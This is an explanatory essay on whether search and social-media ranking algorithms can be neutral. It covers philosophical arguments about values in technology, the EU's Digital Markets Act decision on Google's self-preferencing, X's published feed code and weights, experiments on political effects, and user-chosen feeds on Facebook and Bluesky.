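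Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others. A doctor deciding whether to give a child a polio vaccine and a vet deciding whether to give it to a monkey face different consequences if they are wrong. No single verdict on the vaccine's safety could suit both, but they can use the same probability. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that settling on a probability also means accepting a claim on incomplete evidence, so the same problem arises there.

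Jeffrey's division of labour resembles the design of many ranking systems, where a model estimates probabilities and a formula turns them into an order. It might answer the charge that the model contains values, at least if Rudner's answer fails. It does little to defend the search engine as a whole, because a search engine has to present pages in some order, and choosing that order is the kind of decision Jeffrey wanted scientists to leave to others.

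In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Heather Douglas distinguishes two roles for values in science. In a direct role, a value is itself a reason for a conclusion. In an indirect role, it affects only how much evidence a scientist requires. Douglas allows the indirect role throughout research but forbids the direct one when scientists assess evidence. In earlier work she discussed studies of rats exposed to dioxin, an industrial pollutant, in which pathologists had to classify borderline liver samples. A pathologist deciding how to treat doubtful samples may weigh the harm of missing a cancer against the burden of needless regulation, but may not call a sample benign because she would like dioxin to be safe. A search engine operator could follow a similar rule by requiring better evidence of reliability from pages about drug doses than from pages about film stars, because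 errors about doses can kill, while not demoting medical pages because it dislikes their conclusions.

Two philosophers have carried the dispute into machine learning. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2023), Gabbrielle Johnson argues that values enter the design of a learning program as well as its data and its use. She treats the COMPAS dispute as part of the debate on inductive risk, since a designer has to weigh wrongly flagging people against missing reoffenders. In *Theory Choice, Non-Epistemic Values, and Machine Learning* (2020), Ravit Dotan argues from the no-free-lunch theorem that accuracy alone cannot justify preferring one theory to another, so social or moral values naturally enter the choice. Johnson's case is stronger because both kinds of error harm identifiable people. Dotan's conclusion requires a further step, since an inductive bias need not express any social or moral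 value.

Phillips-Brown extends his argument to most of the algorithms that have growing power over people's lives, and finds several ways an aim can leave results open. Qualification for a job, like relevance, has many dimensions. A tool that sorts foster children into low, medium and high risk of abuse if they return home needs a threshold, and the aim of identifying high risk does not determine whether "high" begins at 10%, 20% or 50%. A tool for pretrial detention may combine the risk of a new crime with the risk that the defendant fails to appear in court, and neither aim determines how to weigh one risk against the other. The argument does not apply to algorithms whose aims completely determine every result, because they leave no results open for other values to settle.

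### Whether a tool can have values

All of this assumes that an algorithm can contain values. Joseph Pitt argued in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"* (2014) that only people have values and that artefacts do not contain them. Someone who examines a bridge or its plans will find materials and measurements, but no values. Pitt also asks whose wishes the object would contain, given how many people contribute to a large project.

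Pitt was responding in part to Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). Winner's most famous example is his claim that the planner Robert Moses built low bridges over Long Island's parkways so that buses could not carry poor and Black New Yorkers to the beach. Historians have since disputed this, partly because the law already barred buses from those roads. Winner's tomato harvester is a better example for search engines. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine too expensive for small farms, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 to about 600 in roughly a decade. Winner did not think anyone had plotted against the small growers, but the design still favoured large farms.

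In *Can Technology Embody Values?* (2014), Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes take a middle position. They hold that an artefact embodies a value if its designers intended it to serve that value and its designed properties enable it to do so. A sea dike embodies safety because engineers designed it to protect people and it can. This answers Pitt's demand to be shown the value, since both the artefact's properties and the record of its design can be inspected. By this standard, a filter that blocks images of child abuse embodies the protection of children. A ranking algorithm that gives heavy weight to salience, and happens to hurt small shops as a result, does not embody hostility to them, because nobody chose the weight for that purpose, though Winner would still count the effect as political.

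For the ranking of search results, much of this disagreement is about whether the values are in the code or only in the engineers' heads. Google's engineers can change a weight in a day, and the owners of a site that drops to the eighth page lose the same traffic in either case. Pitt's view also gives operators no defence. If algorithms have no values, they are neutral only in the sense that a hammer is, and the people who set the weights are answerable for them.

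### Search neutrality as a rule

In *Some Skepticism about Search Neutrality* (2010), Grimmelmann drew a practical conclusion from similar doubts. He examined several proposed definitions of search neutrality and thought none of them fit to be law. He argued that a policy of ranking by relevance alone was unworkable. Critics had attacked Google for showing antisemitic sites to Americans who searched for "jew", and also for not showing them to Germans. Some users want such sites and others do not, and Grimmelmann was wary of an authority that tells people what they ought to see. To enforce relevance in general, a regulator would need its own measure of relevance to check Google's against, and would itself face the problem of the hurricane pages.

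Phillips-Brown does not discuss policy, but his treatment of bias suggests a narrower rule. If every search engine lets in values from outside its aim, then all of them have what he calls external-values bias, and complaining about it seems pointless. He therefore distinguishes two kinds. A search engine has overriding bias when it ranks a less relevant page above a more relevant one because of another value. It has supplementing bias when it uses another value to order pages that are incomparable in relevance. Only supplementing bias is unavoidable, and people can still object to the particular value used. When pages are incomparable in relevance, an operator could favour its own products, or it could rank pages that discourage suicide above pages that explain methods. Both are supplementing bias, but few people would object to the second.

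He uses the same reasoning to distinguish global neutrality, which excludes every outside value, from local neutrality, which excludes only values of a certain kind. A search engine is locally neutral about its operator's finances if they play no role in its rankings. Local neutrality is possible even though global neutrality is not, and it covers the most serious part of the Raffs' complaint. It would not have guaranteed Foundem a good ranking, because a heavy weight on salience can hurt small businesses just as it hurts little-known parties.

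European law now contains a rule of this narrower kind. The Digital Markets Act forbids designated "gatekeepers", very large platforms that other businesses depend on, to rank their own services more favourably than similar ones from third parties. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, sets out the Commission's three-part test:

- Google offers a service distinct from its search engine and shows it in or beside the search results.
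- Other companies offer similar services that also appear there.
- Google treats its own service more favourably.

The second and third parts require comparing how Google treats two services, and no part requires a general theory of relevance. Phillips-Brown describes the 2017 case as one in which Google ranked its own products above more relevant ones. An investigator can establish unequal treatment without proving that, by showing that one service is eligible for a box with pictures and filters while its rivals are not.

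The hardest judgements fall under the first part, because Google can argue that a box of flights or football scores is simply a better search result. The Commission decided that a unit is a separate service if, for example, users can filter and compare offers in it with a view to buying, or if Google fills it from a pre-selected pool of sources instead of searching the web at large. Rijo reports that Google's sports results counted as separate on the second ground because they relied mainly on licensed data, while sites such as Kicker.de and lequipe.fr had to compete in the ordinary rankings. A solitaire game also counted as separate because Google had written it.

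Google had to comply with the Digital Markets Act from March 2024 and said a year later that it already did, according to the European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026). On 23 July 2026 the Commission found that Google was not complying with respect to nine services, including shopping, flights, hotels and translation. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) attributes €460 million of the €890 million to self-preferencing in search and the rest to restrictions on app developers. The Commission gave Google 60 days to comply or face further penalties of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover. Google had already begun testing new displays, and the Commission called its changes for free shopping, hotel and flight results "substantial progress towards compliance". Foo, in *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine*, reported that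 the company would probably avoid more fines. Law360's *Kelkoo Says Google's EU Fine Supports UK Damages Claim* reports that in September the price-comparison site Kelkoo cited the decision in its British damages claim against Google.

The rule suits a dominant company better than search engines in general. Phillips-Brown imagines a market of forty search engines, each with a share below 3%, in which some openly favour their own products. He suggests that this might be fair because users could easily switch. Google's rivals in shopping and travel have no comparable alternative to its search engine, which is why the law singles out gatekeepers.

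The Commission and Google are still discussing how the decision applies to AI Overviews and AI Mode, in which a language model writes an answer. Phillips-Brown's argument extends to such answers, since a three-sentence explanation of hurricanes also requires a choice between covering Katrina and covering the physics of storms. Self-preferencing is harder to detect in these answers because there may be no list in which to compare the positions of two shops. An investigator would have to repeat many queries and record how often the answers mention or link to Google's services and to their rivals. Once such answers carry advertising, the investigator would also need to separate paid placements from the rest.

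## X's feed: published code and a learned ranking

Google keeps its ranking code secret, so outsiders can test its claims only by comparing results. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its For You feed, which mixes posts from followed accounts with posts from strangers. When the company first released code, in March 2023, Elon Musk, who had bought it the year before, promised that anyone interested could determine "with reasonable accuracy" what the feed would probably show. In January 2026 his artificial intelligence company, xAI, published a rewritten system as *x-algorithm*. In the README, the file that introduces the code, xAI wrote that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". If so, nobody at X decides which kinds of posts do well, because a model learns from each user's behaviour what that user will react to.

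### From written rules to a learned model

A feature is information that a model receives as input. Engineers call it hand-engineered if a person specified how to compute it, as with the reputation score from 0 to 100 that Twitter's older system gave each account. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found that if an author had paid for a blue checkmark, that system's 2023 code multiplied a post's score by 4 for viewers who followed the author and by 2 for viewers who did not. By September 2025, those multipliers had been removed or were in code that no longer ran, but the ranking model still received the checkmark as an input. Payment could therefore still raise or lower a post's score, by an amount that could not be determined from the code.

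On 10 January 2026, Musk promised to release the new code and then publish updates monthly, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The next major releases came in May and August.

| Release | What X published | What X kept back |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | The main ranking code, and signal weights in a separate file | Model parameters and data |
| September 2025 | Code that uses labels from Grok, xAI's language model | Production values of the 30 signal weights, which all appear as zero |
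| January 2026 | A rewritten system with a demonstration model | Production signal weights |
| May 2026 | More sources of candidates, including advertisements and topics | Production signal weights |
| August 2026 | Production signal weights, filter rules and training code | Live model parameters and some filter settings |

### How a post reaches the feed

When a user opens the feed, a component called Thunder fetches recent posts from the accounts the user follows. Two others, SimClusters and Phoenix, find posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. SimClusters sorts accounts into communities with similar interests. Phoenix is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. xAI adapted it from the published code of Grok-1, an early version of its language model, to predict a user's actions from their history.

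Phoenix then ranks the combined pool. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code, counts about sixty predictions for each post, including the chance that the viewer will like it, reply to it, copy its link or report it, and how many seconds they will spend on it. Phoenix computes each post's base score without reference to the other candidates. The system multiplies each prediction by a signal weight and adds up the results, as in the general formula for recommenders.

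The system then selects 50 posts from a few thousand candidates, checks them against visibility rules, and delivers 35. It may reorder them again so that advertisements appear only next to posts it classes as safe for brands. If the user refreshes within three minutes, the system can reuse the scores it has already computed.

### What people still set

xAI's claim may be accurate if it covers only the transformer's inputs. But the August release contains many settings, chosen by people, that affect the order of posts.

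| What people set | Setting in the August release |
|---|---|
| Actions counted | A yes/no prediction of whether the viewer will linger on a post has a weight of 0, while each predicted second of viewing has a weight of 0.004 |
| Mutual follows | If the author and the viewer follow each other, the reply weight for the author's original posts rises from 5 to 20 |
| Repeated authors | An author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, with a floor of 25% |
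| Strangers | X multiplies the scores of their posts by 0.75, and does the same to replies and reposts from followed accounts |
| Small accounts | One post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers can move up to about position 15 or 16 |
| Filters | Posts by strangers must pass 26 checks that do not apply to followed accounts |
| Training signals | A viewer's negative reaction affects ranking only if the post appeared in that viewer's home feed |

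Most of these rules have an obvious purpose. The discount for repeated authors, for example, stops one prolific account from filling the screen, but someone still had to set its floor at 25% rather than, say, 40%. Some filters also reflect values from outside the company. One removes certain posts from recommendations to comply with Brazilian law on the 2026 elections. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that another setting, a label reserved for emergencies, keeps a post out of the home feed and puts it behind a warning.

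The transformer has replaced many human judgements about what interests a particular person, but the operator still decides how much each type of reaction counts, and it influences the character of the feed most through that decision.

### Two posts under the August weights

Antipov lists the main production weights, and Social Media Today gives rounded versions of the negative ones. A like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a follow 4, and a reply, quote or direct message 5. Copying the link has a weight of 20. The negative weights are much larger in magnitude: −31.2 for blocking the author, −43.2 for tapping "not interested", −58.8 for muting and −234 for reporting.

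Suppose a viewer follows the accounts that published two new posts. Post R is a news report about a rail strike, and post T is a taunt aimed at supporters of a political party. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights are X's.

| Predicted action | Weight | Probability, R | Contribution, R | Probability, T | Contribution, T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.0500 | 0.040 | 0.0200 |
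| Reply | 5 | 0.004 | 0.0200 | 0.020 | 0.1000 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.010 | 0.0100 | 0.008 | 0.0080 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.003 | 0.0600 | 0.001 | 0.0200 |
| Not interested | −43.2 | 0.0003 | −0.0130 | 0.0010 | −0.0432 |
| Report | −234 | 0.00001 | −0.0023 | 0.00010 | −0.0234 |
| Score | | | 0.1247 | | 0.0814 |

The news report ranks above the taunt only because of the negative weights. Without them, the taunt would lead by 0.148 to 0.140. If the viewer and both authors follow each other, the reply weight becomes 20, and the taunt leads by 0.3814 to 0.1847. The taunt overtakes the news report once the reply weight exceeds about 7.7.

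In 2023, X weighted replies more heavily than that, counting each one 27 times as much as a like, compared with 10 times in August 2026. Restoring the old ratio would raise the reply weight to 13.5, and the taunt would rank higher, 0.2514 to 0.1587.

Each weight multiplies the probability that one viewer will act, so a link that somebody has already copied does not count as 40 likes. News accounts reported that copying a link counts 40 times as much as a like, but 40 is only the ratio of the weights. In the example, copying the link adds only slightly more than the like to post R's score, because the viewer is much less likely to do it. The same mistake produced a popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which is 234 divided by 0.5. On 14 August, X's developers added an explanation that the average predicted probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of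 a like, so a report needs a large weight to have any effect.

### What published code cannot show

The August file shows the weights that X chose to publish, but it cannot prove that X's servers use them. Bekavac and Mayer raise this problem about published code in general, and their audit of the September 2025 release found others. They traced each decision back from the finished feed through about 615,000 lines of code. In 13 places, code that was in use depended on something X had not released, such as a model, a list or a setting. They also found 36 references to settings from 2023 in code that the feed no longer used. A reader who didn't notice that this code was unused could easily have accused X of applying rules it had abandoned.

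The 2026 release includes the signal weights, which had been one of the largest gaps, but *What's missing*, a guide to the August code, lists other omissions. X did not publish Phoenix's live parameters, its advertising auction, or the prompts for Grox, a component that classifies posts. Several cut-offs for the severity of harmful content appear as the placeholder 9.99. X did publish Phoenix's training code and synthetic data for experiments, so an outsider can train a small version, but only on the behavior of invented users. Whether the real model predicts more replies to posts from one party depends on how real users behaved and on what earlier versions of the feed showed them.

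Published code also goes out of date. Musk said in 2023 that X would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, yet the repository that Bekavac and Mayer audited received only two substantive updates after its first release. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted that the file of ranking weights had changed soon after the 2023 release, and that platforms often adjust such numbers. Some settings also differ between groups of users because X is running experiments.

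In July 2026 Musk said X would publish its entire codebase "with no exceptions" after a security review, and outside reviewers would check that it matched the software on X's servers, according to The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026). Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, noted that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. On 25 July Musk wrote that all the code would be public the following month and subject to a third-party audit. X had not then named an auditor or described a procedure, as 凤凰网's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”* (2026) reported.

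A serious audit would have to cover the live settings and the model parameters as well as the code, because X can change the order of every feed without editing the code. The audit would also have to be repeated or continuous, because X could adjust the feed after any single audit.

X is also testing a tool called Under the Hood, which lets selected users download a summary of the labels that may have limited their posts' visibility over the past month. This can help someone who suspects hidden restrictions on their account, but researchers still have to measure what users see to establish whether the feed as a whole favours a party.

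### The experiment of 2023

The best evidence on political effects comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, Nature, 2026), which reports an experiment run in the summer of 2023 without X's cooperation. The polling company YouGov recruited active American users. The researchers randomly assigned them to either the For You feed or a time-ordered feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

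Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the time-ordered one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off. The table gives their estimates in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

| Outcome | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|
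| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| View that investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All political attitudes combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on had statistically significant effects on every outcome except the last, while switching it off had no significant effects. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the distribution to about the 55th percentile. About 20% of those who stayed on the time-ordered feed considered the investigations of Trump unacceptable, compared with 25% of those who switched to the algorithm. These changes are modest, but they came from seven weeks of using one app, and X has a great many users.

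A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants saw on each feed. The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts by 2.9 percentage points and the share of liberal posts by 1.0. It changed the mix of sources much more. News organisations supplied 27% of posts in the time-ordered feed and 11% in the algorithmic one, while political activists' share rose from 22% to 27%.

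Gauthier and colleagues point to the accounts people followed to explain why switching the algorithm off did not reverse its effects. Participants who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in the time-ordered feed too. After the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in these participants' time-ordered feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in those of participants who had never switched. This may also explain why a 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no effect on political attitudes.

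The explanation is plausible but not proven. People on the time-ordered feed had chosen it over the default, and they may differ from other users in ways that make them easier to influence. The effects of switching the algorithm on were estimated from only 1,206 of the 4,965 participants, so they are imprecise, and the combined effect could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.21. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of it. X has since replaced the tested system with Phoenix, which may not have the same effects.

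### Whether the feed only mirrors its users

A defender of X could accept all these findings and still deny that the company favours conservatives. They could argue that the model learns what users react to, so if conservative posts rank higher, it is because users react to them more.

Twitter's history gives this defence some support. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2022), Ferenc Huszár and other researchers, several of them at Twitter, compared users of the algorithmic feed with a random group that had kept the time-ordered one. The algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied. Musk did not own Twitter then, so his politics cannot explain that result. Gauthier and colleagues also found that the algorithm promoted liberal activists to Democrats as well as conservative activists to Republicans and independents,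 as one would expect from a system that follows its users' tastes.

But people do not always want more of what they react to, as Smitha Milli and colleagues showed for Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, reported on 18 August 2026, suggests one reason. Ziv Epstein of Stanford University and colleagues collected the For You and time-ordered feeds of 715 American users and surveyed their values. According to 凤凰网's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026), the algorithm tended to show people posts that conflicted with their values. These posts made them uncomfortable or angry and more likely to reply, and the system learned from the replies to show them more such posts. Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*,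 reports that the effect was stronger for Democrats.

This fits a detail of the Nature experiment. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats, but only from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. If Democrats reply to conservative posts because the posts annoy them, a model that counts replies will treat the annoyance as interest, and the feed will reflect their behavior more accurately than their preferences.

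Two further findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that the feed simply reflects users' behaviour. An audit of the 2024 US election campaign, which Bekavac and Mayer cite, found that the default feeds of newly created accounts leaned right. A new account has almost no behaviour to reflect, so the lean must have come from other users' behaviour or from the operator's settings. The Nature experiment found that the algorithm changed whom people followed. A system that changes people's behaviour and then learns from it is partly reflecting the effects of its own earlier rankings.

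X's response to the August study weakens the defence further. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, said that X had since adjusted the algorithm and cut recommendations of such posts by a factor of about ten. If he is right, X could control how much provocation appeared in the feed. The feed does reflect users' reactions, but the operator decides which ones count and how much.

### Telling an intended slant from an unintended one

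An operator can be responsible for a slant without having wanted it. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* argues that whether the operator wanted it no longer matters much in practice. On its account, right-wing populists attract a disproportionate share of reactions by using insults and emotional language, and a model trained on reactions learns to promote them, so Musk doesn't need to tell programmers to write his views into the code. The argument explains how a slant could arise without instructions, but it doesn't show that Musk kept reactions as the training objective for the sake of that slant, since an owner who cared only about advertising revenue might have made the same choice.

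Explicit favouritism is easiest to identify because it takes the form of an override. In *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system for showing you all his tweets first* (2023), the journalists Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported that Twitter's engineers had multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000. He had complained after his post about the Super Bowl drew fewer views than one by President Joe Biden. Because the multiplier applied only to Musk, it can be explained without any theory about users' tastes.

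Evidence from timing is weaker. In *A computational analysis of potential algorithmic bias on platform X during the 2024 US election*, Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic (2024) found that views of Musk's posts rose sharply relative to those of other prominent accounts around 13 July 2024. Musk endorsed Trump that day, which would have given him a reason to promote his own posts. But a gunman had also shot at Trump that day, and public interest in Musk's posts may have jumped without any change to the algorithm.

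To detect a subtler slant, an auditor would need the model's predictions. The auditor could take conservative and liberal posts with the same predicted chance of a reply and compare how often viewers actually replied. If the conservative posts drew fewer replies than predicted and the liberal posts did not, the model would be overestimating replies to conservative posts. This is the calibration test from the debate over risk scores, applied to posts. If the predictions were accurate for both sides, the auditor could recompute the feed with other signal weights. If a slant appeared at a reply weight of 5 but vanished at 2, it would come from the choice of weight. If it persisted at every reasonable setting, it would come mainly from the users, the pool of posts or the filters.

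These checks would show where the slant arises, but not why someone chose a weight of 5. That requires evidence about people, such as internal messages or what managers did once they learned of the effect. X has had the means to learn of it. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 code could label each post as left, right or neutral and count how many of each kind every viewer received. According to a comment in the code, the label is used only for measurement, and nothing in the release contradicts this. The logging is off by default, and only X knows whether anyone turned it on. If someone did and the counts showed a slant, it would also have been a decision to leave the weights unchanged.

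### Proceedings in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act imposes some duties on very large platforms regardless of their intent. They must disclose the main parameters of their recommenders, offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, and assess and reduce the risks their design creates, including risks to elections. The Act does not specify how much weight each signal should get. Vetted researchers can request non-public data, and Bekavac and Mayer propose using their list of gaps to decide what to request.

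In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Act for the misleading design of its paid checkmark and for failings in its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. None of these breaches concerned ranking. A separate investigation that began in December 2023 covers the recommender. In January 2026 the Commission extended it to include X's switch to a Grok-based ranking system and opened a new inquiry into the risks of Grok.

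In July 2025 the Paris prosecutor's office announced a criminal investigation into whether X had manipulated its algorithm. X denied the allegation, called the case politically motivated and refused a request for access to its recommendation algorithm. Investigators searched X's Paris offices in February 2026. The weights that X published in August 2026 could help them reconstruct how the feed ranked posts at that time, but the complaints behind the case date from early 2025, when X used a different system and did not publish the weights.

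## Feeds without the platform's ranking: time order, user choice and outside re-ranking

An audit would still leave X in control of its ranking, and some critics would rather take that control away from the platform. A feed can show posts in time order, users can choose a ranking that somebody else designed, or outside software can reorder posts before users see them. Researchers have studied all of these with real users. Posts still have to appear in some order, so each method replaces the platform's ranking with another person's choice or another rule.

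### The 2020 experiment with time order

The largest test of a time-ordered feed took place around the 2020 US election, when Meta let academic researchers change the Facebook and Instagram feeds of people who had agreed to take part. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared a random group given a time-ordered feed with a group that kept the usual ranking. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform, and the experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December.

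People with the time-ordered feed spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, they saw more political posts, more posts from untrustworthy sources and more from moderate friends, but fewer uncivil posts, according to UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023). The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower under Facebook's usual ranking than under time order. Yet the researchers found no measurable effect on participants' political attitudes.

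In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that Facebook's usual ranking had changed during the study. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the news feed, meant to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news. For part of the experiment, the comparison group therefore had a feed designed to show less untrustworthy news than usual. In a separate dataset from Meta, the researchers found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% in the period from election day, 3 November, until the following March.

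For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the time-ordered feed, an equally long ranked feed had about 59. By a rough calculation, undoing a 24% cut for the 50 days of the study that followed the election would raise that number to about 68, and undoing it for the whole three months would raise it to 78. The ranked feed would still have contained less untrustworthy material than the time-ordered one. But the two teams defined such material differently. Guess and colleagues counted posts by users with two or more reports against them, whereas the critics counted links to outlets that a rating service had marked down for factual reporting. The critics add that election rumours may have surged in November, in which case the changes had a larger effect than the 24% suggests.

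Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. That answers the criticism in principle, but their paper did not report the 63 changes, so readers could not have known that the ranking had changed midway. The finding on attitudes is open to the same doubt, since a toned-down algorithm may polarise people less than the ordinary one. That finding also applies only to switching an algorithm off, which had no significant effect on attitudes in the later experiment on X either.

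Nothing suggests that Meta made the changes to influence the study, but it controlled one side of the comparison throughout. Academics commonly register their plans before an experiment begins. Bagchi and colleagues point out that platforms do not register changes to their algorithms, so a company that knew it was being studied could improve its ranking while the study ran.

### Why time order is also a rule

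Time order is in effect a ranking formula that gives all the weight to the time of posting. It looks neutral because nobody chooses which posts do well, but it favors people who post often. The blog post *Notes on Bluesky* complains of feeds cluttered by "That One Person Who Posts 1,000 Tweets Every Day". If a reader followed this person and 200 others who each post five times a day, half the feed would come from a single account. That account would have written about 15 of the newest 30 posts, and at most about 15 of the other 200 accounts would appear among them.

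The rule also favours people who post shortly before the reader looks. A political campaign can exploit both tendencies by posting all day and most heavily in the evening, without guessing what any model predicts. An operator can correct for this, as X does when it ranks repeated posts by one author lower, but the feed is then no longer purely in time order. By the aim-relative standard, a time-ordered feed is neutral if its stated aim is to show the latest posts from followed accounts, although that aim itself favours people who post often.

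Researchers often use time order as the baseline when they measure what an algorithm amplifies. Against that baseline, Facebook's ranking suppressed political posts and amplified uncivil ones. The same data could also be described as time order amplifying political posts and suppressing uncivil ones, so the comparison shows how the two rules differ but not which one is biased. The experiment on X showed another weakness of this baseline, since the algorithm had already changed whom people followed.

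### The European right to a feed without profiling

Users can have a time-ordered feed only if the platform provides one, and the drop in time spent during the 2020 experiment gives platforms a commercial reason to hide it. The EU's Digital Services Act limits this. Article 27 requires platforms with several ranking options to let users switch at any time, with a control that is directly and easily reachable from the part of the app where the ranking applies. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer an option without profiling for each of their recommenders. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to assess or predict someone's interests and behaviour.

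The Act does not require time order. A list of the day's most popular posts, the same for everyone, would also avoid profiling. The Act gives users the right to refuse ranking based on profiling, but the platform designs the alternative.

In 2025, Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling, but users struggled to find it, and the apps returned to the profiled feed whenever someone closed them. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom and other European organisations complained to the Irish regulator that April. Bits of Freedom later sued Meta's Irish subsidiary in Amsterdam, ahead of the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October.

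The Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta on 2 October 2025. According to Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, the court reasoned that a user who turns profiling off and then moves to another section of the app has not decided to turn it back on, and that making people repeat the choice every time leads to "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy. The court ordered Meta to keep each user's choice until the user changed it, and to make the option easy to reach on the pages where it was hard to find, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay. Stray and colleagues, in their survey of recommender design, observe that users can feel in control of a recommender without having control of it, and a setting that resets without notice gives them that feeling without much actual control.

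Meta told the court that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. The appeal court suspended the order until the end of 2025, and Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling. About 4% of users did not get them until mid-March. Shortly before the appeal hearing, Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the law, saying it would contest the point in full proceedings. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Judgment* (2026), issued on 10 March, upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of non-compliance. Bits of Freedom had asked for a maximum of €100 million.

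The judges disagreed with Bits of Freedom's argument that a small downward arrow was too obscure a sign for the menu that leads to the other feed. They thought most users would understand it. Bits of Freedom also complained that Meta removed useful functions from the app for people who chose the unprofiled feed, but the judges did not consider this because no claim was attached to it. The complaint matters for the right to an unprofiled feed, because a platform that is allowed to make that feed worse can discourage people from using it without hiding it.

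In May 2026 Bits of Freedom reported that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. The orders protect only users in the Netherlands. Meta argues that the matter belongs to the European Commission, not national courts, but as of July 2026 the Commission had not explained what Article 27 requires of a platform's design. Fabbri ends by asking whether people will use the controls once they have them.

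### Middleware and Bluesky's custom feeds

A more ambitious proposal would let outsiders design the alternatives. In *How to Save Democracy From Technology* (2021), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, with Barak Richman and Ashish Goel, argued that the main danger of large platforms is their power over political debate, however they currently use it. They proposed "middleware", software from competing firms that would rank and filter a platform's posts for each user, while the platform continued to store posts and connect people. One user might choose a feed from a civil rights organisation and another a family-friendly one. Governments would also find it harder to suppress speech by pressuring a handful of companies.

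Bluesky, a social network that resembles the old Twitter, introduced something close to this in 2023. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, call its custom feeds the first large-scale example of middleware for recommendation. AT Protocol's *Custom Feeds*, the guide to the open standard on which Bluesky runs, describes how one works:

1. The user opens a custom feed, and Bluesky's server looks up the address of the outside server that runs it.
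2. Bluesky's server sends a request that identifies the user.
3. The outside server returns a list of posts in order, as bare identifiers.
4. Bluesky's server fills in the text, pictures and names, and sends the result to the user's app.

In the third step, Bluesky places no constraints on the list the feed's creator returns, as Greenwood and Garg (2026) note in *Paper Skygest*. Their feed takes posts by people the user follows, keeps those about academic papers, and shows them newest first. About a thousand people use it each day. Plain time order favours people who post often, and another feed, "Quiet Posters", reverses this by favouring those who seldom post.

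The most-liked custom feed, For You, runs on a gaming PC in its creator's living room. Spacecowboy, in *Serving the For You feed*, explains that it finds people who liked the same posts as the user and shows what else they have liked recently. This is collaborative filtering, the method GroupLens used. Willison (2026), in *Serving the For You feed*, put the feed's following at around 72,000 people in April 2026.

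Few people seem to have moved beyond the feeds that Bluesky provides, a time-ordered one called Following and a personalised one called Discover. In January 2026 Zhou and colleagues counted 88,302 custom feeds. Only 49,069 had any likes, half of those had three or fewer, and just 121 feeds had more than 1,000. Custom feeds had 1.32 million likes in total and Bluesky had 33.2 million accounts, so at most 4% of accounts had liked one. The real share is probably smaller, because some people like several. In an earlier count, reported in *Bluesky* (2024), 139,033 users had given 295,902 likes, or about two each. At that ratio, the share in 2026 would be about 2%.

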